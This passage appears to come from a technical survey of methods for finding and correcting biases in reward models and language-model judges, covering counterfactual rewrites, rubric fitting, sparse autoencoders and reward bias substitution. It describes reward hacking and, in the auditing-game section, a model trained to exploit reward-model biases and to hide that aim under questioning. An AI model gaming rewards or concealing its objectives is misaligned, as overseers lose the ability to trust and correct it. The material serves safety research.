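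### Why one rewrite is not enough

All these measurements rely on counterfactual pairs, and a rewrite usually changes more than the attribute being tested. In the final test, using long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the reward by 6.37 points with GPT-5 mini's rewrites but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku's. The two models must have changed something else, or made the same change very differently.

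In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how such side effects distort an estimate. They measured how much a reward model's scores for film reviews depend on whether the review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, which they used to rewrite the reviews, corrects such errors without being asked. In one example, the original review scored −7.6, and the rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the whole difference comes from the typing errors.

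Their solution is to rewrite the review again, so that it starts with a vowel once more. This second rewrite scored −5.6, the same as the first, so the estimated effect is zero. In general, let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be response $y$ rewritten to have the attribute ($w=1$) or to lack it ($w=0$). The estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,} \\ r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

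Both texts in each comparison have passed through the rewriting model, so its tendencies affect both and cancel out on average, without the developer having to name them.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the side effects do not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's own. In the vowel experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typing errors the researchers added. The estimates from a single rewrite, and from comparing the original reviews without rewriting, grew steadily worse.

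On real reward models, the double rewrite showed a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be largely an artifact of such plain comparisons, and Fein and colleagues' padding tests are consistent with this for newer reward models. The double rewrite results also suggested that a reward model designed to be less biased toward length had improved less than it appeared to, and might now penalize complexity.

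Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy compare each original response with a single rewrite. They tell the rewriting models not to correct mistakes, and they use three models so that the side effects differ. However, if all three models share a habit, comparing their rewrites does not reveal it.

A second rewrite would not solve every problem either. Several of the original responses about conspiracy theories and unethical behavior were bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice to see a professional turns a bare refusal into a fuller answer, and the reward model may score a fuller answer higher whatever the added sentence says. Removing the advice makes the answer bare again, so the second rewrite reverses this side effect along with the attribute, which violates the first assumption. To isolate the effect of the advice, a developer could compare it with a different added sentence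 of the same length.

### Describing a reward model's choices in a rubric

OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) starts from a reward model's choices as a whole. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, train a language model to write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, that would lead a judge to make the same choices as the reward model. The judge is another language model, which stays fixed and reads the rubric before comparing two responses. The objective is

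$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big],$$

which is zero when the judge's preference probabilities match the reward model's on every pair. In each round, the writer produces many rubrics, and reinforcement learning makes rubrics with high agreement more likely. The researchers also feed the results of earlier attempts back into the writer's instructions.

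They applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. A leading rubric for Population A ranked relevance and concrete results, which were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", above accuracy. It also listed preferences for accepting the user's premise and for an affirmative, confident tone, and a possible penalty for caution. The rubric for Population B emphasized accuracy and exact compliance with instructions. It penalized fabricated details, long menus of options and extra tips that overshadow the answer.

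Sodhi and colleagues warn that optimizing for Population A's preferences could make a policy more flattering and more prone to confident errors. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the rubrics may reflect those differences as well as differences in taste. A separate reward model for web pages favored visual design over function, and in one case preferred a page with broken buttons.

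For Population A, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement on new pairs. Rubrics trained on the original human labels reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model's choices are less noisy than people's. The first set still leaves roughly a quarter of the choices unexplained, and a rare or small bias could easily account for some of them. Mentioning a bonus that rarely decides a comparison barely improves a rubric's agreement, even though strong optimization can make such a bonus important.

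When a rubric is readable, developers can delete the unwanted criteria and train a policy against a judge that follows the edited version. Sodhi and colleagues doubt that this reliably removes a learned preference. They call for experiments that train policies on edited rubrics and check whether the behavior changes and whether new failures appear.

### Three searches that lead to retraining

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The explainer suggests behaviors that might have earned the higher score. A rewriting model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score, and further training favors explanations that succeed. For the reward model FsfairX, this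 training raised one explainer's success rate from 32% to 48%.

From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers derived six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- restating the user's details
- adding neighboring topics
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last complements Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalize vague hedges. An invented "80–90% confidence" may raise a response's score where "I'm not entirely sure" lowers it.

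To correct such biases, He and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to include the features the reward models favored, then trained the models to still prefer the better response. They also trained a comparison version on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses meant to exploit reward models.

| Reward model | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted data |
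|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of each gain. On a second bias benchmark, targeted data had a larger advantage for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but again a tiny one for Skywork. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than two points in every case. Finding the biases therefore helped, but it helped least for Skywork, which was initially the strongest reward model.

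*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in language models that act as judges. It starts with seven known biases. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse response in each pair to exploit one of them, and the judge chooses between the two responses and explains why. When the judge chooses wrongly, *BIASSCOPE* asks it to explain further, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanation. A new bias is kept if exploiting it raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers.

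This turned up 14 to 48 biases in each of seven judges, including a preference for novel information and one for answers that match a source word for word. Exploiting the biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. Any increase in error rate counted as evidence of a bias, with no test of statistical significance, so some of the biases may be noise.

Length may also explain more of the effect than Lai and colleagues think. On RewardBench, biased rewrites raised one judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate was only 27.9% after the researchers cut the rewrites to the length of the original responses. They conclude that length is not the main cause, even though most of the increase disappeared. Cutting a response may also remove the biased passage, so the test cannot show whether length was the cause.

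New discoveries leveled off within four rounds, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that the search was running out of biases it could find. But that limit depends on the data and the teacher, so a search that stops finding biases may only have run out of suitable examples. When they ran a single round on larger portions of another dataset, the number of biases found for one judge grew from 12 with a quarter of the data to 27 with all of it. For another judge, changing only the teacher changed the total from 9 to 29.

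Training against the discovered biases reduced errors slightly. Lai and colleagues trained two judges on preference data in which the rejected responses had been rewritten to exploit the biases. Error rates on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for one judge and from 21.5% to 20.3% for the other, although both made more errors on safety. Training on the same data without the rewrites raised the error rates to 20.6% and 23.2%, so the rewrites mainly prevented damage from the preference data.

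*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for wrongly scored responses without specifying a bias in advance. Its method, REFORM, generates a response one token at a time using a language model trained to write good responses. At each step, it considers the most likely next tokens and picks the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest reward, with some weight on fluency. The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks the tokens that give the highest reward.

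Pathmanathan and Huang ran this search on 5% of the training pairs and added the failures to the training data with corrected labels. They then tested the new reward model on responses altered with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. They report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although the results with capital letters were slightly worse. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote equally readable and somewhat less harmful responses.

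REFORM can find failures that nobody would think to describe, but it does not explain them. Its labels also assume that the low-scoring responses it finds are actually good. The search deliberately steers a model that writes well toward responses that score badly, and some of these may really be bad. The training data would then label a bad response as the better one. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the responses, but did not do so because of the cost.

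### Biases that the judge shares

A search that compares a reward model with a judge finds only the attributes on which they disagree. If both favor flattery, then $R(A)$ is positive and $J(A)$ is above 0.5, and the program treats flattery as a legitimate preference. In Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search, people reviewed only the attributes that had passed the judge, so they could reject false discoveries but not recover missed ones.

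Language-model judges and reward models are likely to share biases. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which language-model judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style. Reward models often start out as the same kind of language model as the judges, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ten open reward models inherited value biases from the language models they were built on.

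Lai and colleagues' results also suggest that many models share the same biases. They built a harder version of JudgeBench from ten biases found in a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of these comparisons, although the best of the five models erred in 20.4%. The researchers had kept only examples that another large model got wrong, which made high error rates more likely.

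A stronger judge helps but does not remove the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges and found that the measured bias toward padding fell from 0.547 for a small model to about 0.13 for a much stronger one. The stronger model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

Using several judges may add little, because their errors are correlated. The same study estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 within panels of the stronger model. By the standard formula for correlated votes, nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 provide as much information as 1.05 independent judges, and nine with a correlation of 0.7 as much as 1.4. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

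*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that model judges marked wrong answers to factual questions as correct when they would have made the same mistake themselves, and that they often overrated models from the same provider most. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that agreement alone cannot show whether two models reasoned independently or acquired the same tendencies from related training.

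The other searches also depend on a model's judgment. He and colleagues had GPT-5.5 help decide which of the discovered preferences were biases. REFORM has no judge in its search, but its writing models learn from the same human preferences as the reward model, so they may treat an annotator bias as part of what makes a response good. With ARGO, the judge's tendencies can reproduce some of the reward model's choices even when the rubric doesn't account for them. If the judge already tends to choose long answers, a rubric that never mentions length can still achieve high agreement with the reward model, and a person reading it would not learn about the bias.

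Objective answers avoid this problem where they exist. Lai and colleagues use JudgeBench to count errors without relying on another model's judgment, but it covers only subjects such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. For advice or conversation, a developer could have people review the attributes that both the reward model and the judge favor, which the search normally discards. Most of these would be real virtues such as accuracy, so the reviewers would have to pick out the few that are not, and they might favor those attributes too.

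## Searching for unnamed biases in the data and inside the model

A developer can look for biases in the preference data or in the reward model's activations instead of testing the model's scores. These searches do not need a second model to judge which responses are good, but somebody still has to decide whether each feature found is spurious.

### Describing what separates two responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, search preference data with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Sun and colleagues used to suppress Markdown formatting. For an input vector $\mathbf x$, it computes features $\mathbf z$ and a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf x}$:

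$$\mathbf z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathbf W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf x - \mathbf b)\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf x} = \mathbf W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf z + \mathbf b$$

The encoder $\mathbf W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a value for every feature, TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder $\mathbf W_{\text{dec}}$ rebuilds the input from what remains. Training minimizes the error $\lVert \mathbf x - \hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2$. Each input can use only a few features, so a feature is most useful if it captures a pattern that recurs in many inputs. People can often describe such patterns in words.

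The search has five steps:

1. **Subtract.** A text-embedding model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning. The program subtracts the vector of response B from that of response A.
2. **Train.** A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences, with about four active in each pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
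3. **Name.** A language model reads five pairs with very high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It repeats this with other pairs to produce five candidate descriptions.
4. **Check the name.** Another language model uses each description to mark which response has more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The program keeps the best description, and drops the feature if the marks do not correlate significantly with its values. About 20 of the 32 features pass.
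5. **Compare with the labels.** A regression estimates how feature $z_j$ affects the chance that annotators prefer A, holding the difference in word count $\ell$ fixed:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Only the last step uses the labels, so a developer can run the first four before paying annotators. If none of the features relates to confidence, for example, the responses may not vary enough in confidence for the labels to reveal a preference about it.

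Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the features and by how many percentage points each changes a response's predicted win rate.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public website) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early dataset) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
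| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

For two responses of equal length, a change of −31 points could mean that when only one of them refuses, it wins 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%. Visitors to LMArena often voted for an unsafe answer over a correct refusal, whereas the HH-RLHF annotators preferred refusals. Developers commonly merge the two datasets, which gives a reward model contradictory evidence about refusals.

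Few people would have thought to check whether annotators disfavored responses that mention sustainability. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the responses brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. The annotators' choices were reasonable, but a reward model could learn from them to penalize the subject even when a user asks about it.

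Once a developer has found an unwanted preference, they can also use the features to choose which pairs to correct. A reward model trained on LMArena ranked 8.9% of safety comparisons correctly on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

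The regression finds correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the features cause the preferences. They also excluded questions with objectively correct answers because text embeddings probably do not represent correctness. On such questions, a style that accompanies correct answers would look like a style annotators preferred.

### Features as executable tests

In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model writes a short code test for each suspected feature, such as whether a response contains more than five list items. Each test returns true or false for any text, and the language model writes it without seeing the labels. A program runs every test on the whole dataset and keeps the features that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.

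This search covered the six parts of RewardBench 2, with no features specified in advance. In the part that tests whether responses stay on topic, nine of the ten leading features concerned structure rather than particular words, and the main ones were the length and formatting of the rejected responses. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. In the factuality part, Markdown headers predicted the label.

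Ravuru and Srivastava found these patterns in a benchmark's labels. They describe them as known reward-model biases but did not test a reward model. Some of the patterns may be legitimate, since a refusal is often the right response to a harmful request. The patterns still matter for evaluation, because a reward model that penalized length could score well on the on-topic part of the benchmark without detecting digressions.

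Their work on text classifiers shows that a feature can correlate with a label in the data without the classifier relying on it. They also had a language model remove a feature from a text while preserving its meaning, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the search found ten features. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. One feature raised the odds of its associated label tenfold, yet neither classifier used it. On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 features that they could check affected the classifier.

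### Who wrote the response and who judged it

Some useful clues for predicting a label come from how the dataset was made. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), the researchers looked for such clues by comparing how a reward model treats a pair it has trained on with how it treats the same pair when it has not. They trained 25 copies of a reward model on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from that of five. The memorization score is

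$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training data}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair left out}).$$

If copies of the reward model that trained on a pair give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other copies give it 0.4, the score is the difference, 0.5. A high score suggests that the general rules learned from other pairs give the wrong answer for this one, so the reward model has to learn it as an exception.

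The researchers then examined which properties of the pairs predicted these probabilities. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which models had written the two responses. The reward models never received the language models' names, but could identify them by style. They gave higher scores to responses from the language models that people generally preferred, and did much worse on unseen pairs in which a less popular model had written the better response.

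This is a real-data case of the earlier two-writer example. Recognizing the writer helps the reward model on average, but a policy could exploit this by imitating a popular model's style without matching its quality.

In Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the responses, so this clue was absent. The reward models instead did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these annotators' English or topics. Almost all of them joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators used to include more people with less education. The reward models appear to have memorized something about that group's prompts and preferences.

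Other results fit the familiar biases. Reward models applied a preference for long and compliant responses to unseen pairs, but had to memorize cases in which a short answer or a refusal won. All of these results are associations rather than causal estimates, and the scores are noisy because only five copies were left to test each pair. The researchers recommend evaluating reward models on annotator groups and source models absent from the training data. Dataset creators would need to record who wrote and judged each response, which training across environments also requires.

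### Reading the score one feature at a time

Researchers can examine a reward model's activations to see what it learned, whereas searching the data shows what it could have learned. An early example, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on a 7-billion-parameter reward model and looked for the features most responsible for raising or lowering its scores.

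Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model. Their design, SARM, takes activations from the middle of a language model, converts them into sparse features, and computes the score as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

When built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, SARM has 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active for a given response. Each feature's contribution to the score is its value times its weight, so a developer can see exactly where a score came from. Changing one weight affects only responses in which that feature is active. SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary reward model built on a Llama model of similar size, so this transparency did not reduce accuracy.

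It is harder to know what the features mean. GPT-4o described them from examples of text that activate them. It labeled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but the examples include both advice never to ask for sensitive information by email and the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy could therefore raise its score by adding that line, while a developer reading the label would think the reward model was rewarding ethical care. Another feature, labeled as derogatory and offensive, responds to a mild joke about people of three nationalities in a bar.

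Zhang and colleagues show that a developer can adjust a known preference by changing a safety feature's weight, but finding an unknown bias would require someone to read the descriptions of thousands of features and check the examples behind them.

### Tracing a bias back to training pairs

A developer who has measured a bias may also want to know which training pairs caused it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) estimates this with susceptibilities, which measure how the loss on a chosen set of test comparisons would change if one training pair received slightly more weight.

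To avoid retraining the reward model once for every pair, they sample many slightly altered versions of its weights that still fit the training data well. For training pair $j$ and test set $i$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the test set, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. Suppose that the versions that do unusually well on one pair tend to do badly on the test set. The covariance is then negative and the susceptibility positive, so giving that pair more weight should raise the test loss.

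The researchers applied this to RM-Bench, whose Easy comparisons favor elaborate responses and whose Hard comparisons favor plain ones. They aimed to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones, calculated the smallest change in the weights on the training pairs that should achieve this, and retrained the reward model. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs received a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs.

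| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy comparisons | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Hard comparisons | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The reward model relied less on style, but it was no more accurate overall. It also became much worse at preferring a real answer to an unnecessary refusal. On Easy comparisons of this kind, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

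Because every training pair has its own weight, the researchers could look for the cause of the accuracy loss. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently in part because they favor longer responses. But these pairs also train a reward model not to favor needless refusals. When the researchers reset the pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, the accuracy loss shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons was unaffected.

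This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. But RM-Bench had already separated style from correctness, so the method did not have to discover the bias. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suggest that the method could handle biases that are harder to specify, for example by contrasting more and less sycophantic data. Somebody would still have to suspect sycophancy and collect the examples. The estimates took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, though the resulting weights also worked on smaller and larger models of the same family.

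### What comes from the base model

Some biases do not come from the preference data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete response to a prompt. The paper compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

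In the follow-up study of inherited values, Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models with 54 prompts of this kind, using a list of words that psychologists associate with either agency, such as success and ability, or communion, such as love and friendship. The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing instead. The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way, before any preference training, in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

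The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, overcoming the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models trained elsewhere on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap, though their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

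People can disagree about whether a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is a fault, but a difference between two reward models trained on the same data cannot have come from the annotators. The difference probably persists because preference data leave many comparisons undetermined, so the base model influences which of the possible reward models training produces.

Deleting biased pairs or correcting their labels does not remove a preference that the reward model inherited from its base model, and deleting too much could preserve that preference by removing evidence that would have overridden it. Developers can add comparisons that counteract the preference, but they have to know about it first, and searching the preference data will not reveal it. Comparing reward models built on different base models exposes the differences between them, but not the biases that all the base models share.

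### Whether a list is complete

Exhaustive token search tests every possible one-token response. Llama and Gemma share 85,517 tokens, which can form 7.3 billion two-token responses. Christian and colleagues had to use an approximate search for longer responses, and no method can test every possible paragraph.

One way to judge a list of features is to measure how well it predicts the labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Movva and colleagues' features predict preferences with an average score of 0.67, while a fully trained reward model reaches 0.77. The features account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third may come from biases, legitimate judgments and details of the prompt that the features do not represent.

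A list of features could predict every label and still be incomplete. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128, predictions did not improve, but the number of distinct, well-described features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. The extra features rarely add to what the first ones predict, so a developer who judged the list by its predictions would stop at 24. A policy might still learn to use one of the other 48 in every response.

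A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. UNMASK tested 95 candidate features in the part of RewardBench 2 about following precise instructions, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this part may have no surface pattern, or may have one that their tests cannot express. A shift in topic or writing style, for example, is hard to write as a short true-or-false test.

Developers could also estimate the total number of biases by comparing two independent searches, with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one search finds 20 biases, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first search found two thirds of the second one's biases. If it also found two thirds of all biases, there are 30 in total, and five of them are on neither list. But some biases are easier to find than others, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. Two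 searches that use similar language models would probably also miss some of the same biases.

Researchers can test a search method more directly on data where they already know some of what it should find. In a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, UNMASK recovered six of the eight identity groups that people had annotated, missing "male" and "female". A simpler method based on word statistics recovered none. For reward models, researchers can plant biases and count how many the search finds, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did to test the first step of their evolutionary search.

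### Audits with implanted preferences

Researchers at Anthropic implanted a hidden objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit biases it attributed to reward models, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version of the model organism built from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for film recommendations at the end of an answer. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited these biases, leaving out five of them. The model also came to exploit the five omitted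 biases more, so it had learned a general aim of scoring highly with reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim under questioning.

They tried four ways of exposing the objective:

| Method | Before concealment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning by another language model | Usually obtained a confession | Almost never |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Often revealed the objective | Almost never |
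| Having the model complete a text about a strangely behaving assistant | Revealed it more often than writing user messages did | Almost never |
| Examining sparse-autoencoder features | Not the focus of the test | Found a feature active where the model exploited a bias |

When the original model wrote the user's message, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases, and when it completed the text, 11.4% did. Both methods failed in the replication, so a method that works on one implant may not work on another, even when the objective is the same.

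The sparse autoencoder came from the ordinary Llama model and had not been trained on the implanted biases. The researchers looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn and found one that responded when the model cited a country's population, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. The model had learned that reward models score all these behaviors highly, though they otherwise have little in common.

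This does not yet show that an auditor could find an unknown bias. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they did not run a new game to test whether the feature would help a team that didn't know. In ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor might have dismissed it.

The implant may also be easier to detect from the model's internals than ordinary reward hacking. Its training documents presented all 52 habits as reward-model biases, which could lead the model to represent them together. A policy that learns to favor goblins during reinforcement learning has no such documents linking its habits, so they may not share a feature.

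## Why removing one bias can move exploitation to another

When a developer removes a bias that a search has found, such as a bonus for long answers, the policy still maximizes the remaining reward, including any bonuses for other spurious features. It may now exploit one of those features more than before, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Their theory describes what changes when a developer edits the reward and trains again, whereas earlier theories of reward hacking mostly take the learned reward as fixed and describe what happens when a policy optimizes it.

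### Measured reliance and the two distributions

The theory needs a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, confidence and quality, each expressed as a number. To measure how far a reward model relies on each of them, a developer fits the learned reward $r$ as a weighted sum of the features on the audit distribution. With $\Phi$ for the column of all the features, the best-fitting weights are

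$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\, r].$$

The weight $g_i$ is the measured reliance on feature $i$. A single-feature correction is any change to the reward model that brings $g_i$ closer to zero. The standard version subtracts the fitted contribution:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, the measured reliance on feature $i$ is now exactly zero, and the reliance on every other feature is unchanged. Both results follow from the algebra, so a developer who repeats the same measurement on the same responses will always find that the correction worked.

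However, the policy learns from its own responses. Training starts from the reference policy and shifts it toward high scores, and features may correlate differently in the resulting distribution of responses, called the policy-induced distribution, than in a benchmark. For example, a benchmark's long answers may be as confident as its short ones, while the reference policy's long answers may be full of hedges. Lamparth and colleagues call this mismatch the measurement-versus-optimization gap.

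### The possible outcomes

They classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same reference policy with the same $\beta$, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They look at how the average true reward changes and how the average of each spurious feature other than the targeted one changes.

| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
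|---|---|---|
| Rises | Clean success | Success with redirection |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Success with redirection is the outcome easiest to mistake for a clean success, because the improvement hides the new bias. "No effect" can also mislead, since the policy may have changed in ways the table doesn't show. For that case, Lamparth and colleagues suggest reporting the KL divergence between the two policies, which is zero only if they are identical.

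### One correction, four outcomes

A small example can produce every cell of this table. Suppose the reference policy's responses to a prompt vary in length $l$, confidence $c$ and quality $q$. The three features follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is $q$, the learned reward is

$$r = l + 0.5\,c + q,$$

and $\beta = 1$. For a normal reference policy with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a reward with weights $w$, completing the square in the earlier formula for the optimal policy gives another normal distribution, with the same covariances and with means

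$$m = \frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the mean of each feature is its own weight plus the weights of the other features times their covariances with it. If confidence and quality are uncorrelated, the original reward gives

$$m_c = 0.5 + \mathrm{cov}(l,c), \qquad m_q = 1 + \mathrm{cov}(l,q).$$

The correction deletes the length term. This removes both covariances from these formulas, so mean confidence changes by $-\mathrm{cov}(l,c)$ and mean quality by $-\mathrm{cov}(l,q)$. Mean length always falls by 1. The table applies the same correction to four reference policies that differ only in the two covariances.

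| cov(length, confidence) | cov(length, quality) | Mean confidence | Mean quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 1.0 | Clean success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 1.0 | Success with redirection |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.3 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 1.3 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |

In the first two rows, the reference policy's long responses tend to be worse, perhaps because it pads responses that have little content. The length bonus therefore lowered quality, and removing it helps. In the last two rows, long responses tend to be better. Length is still spurious, since adding words to a response would not improve it, but the bonus happened to favor good responses, so quality falls without it. With both covariances at zero, responses get shorter and nothing else changes, which is the "no effect" cell. Covariances of −0.5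 and 0 give neutral substitution.

The second and fourth rows also show that a bias can have more influence even when its weight hasn't increased. The weight on confidence stays at 0.5, but the correction removes the length bonus, which had favored long, hedged responses and exactly canceled the confidence bonus.

Rescaling the scores can also move exploitation to another feature. On responses whose three features are independent with variance 1, deleting the length term reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.5 to 1.12. If the developer rescales the corrected reward to restore the original standard deviation, the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1.34. Mean confidence is then 0.67 and mean quality 1.34 in every row. Confidence rises even where it is unrelated to length, and quality rises even in the last two rows, though only from 1.30 to 1.34. All four outcomes become success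 with redirection.

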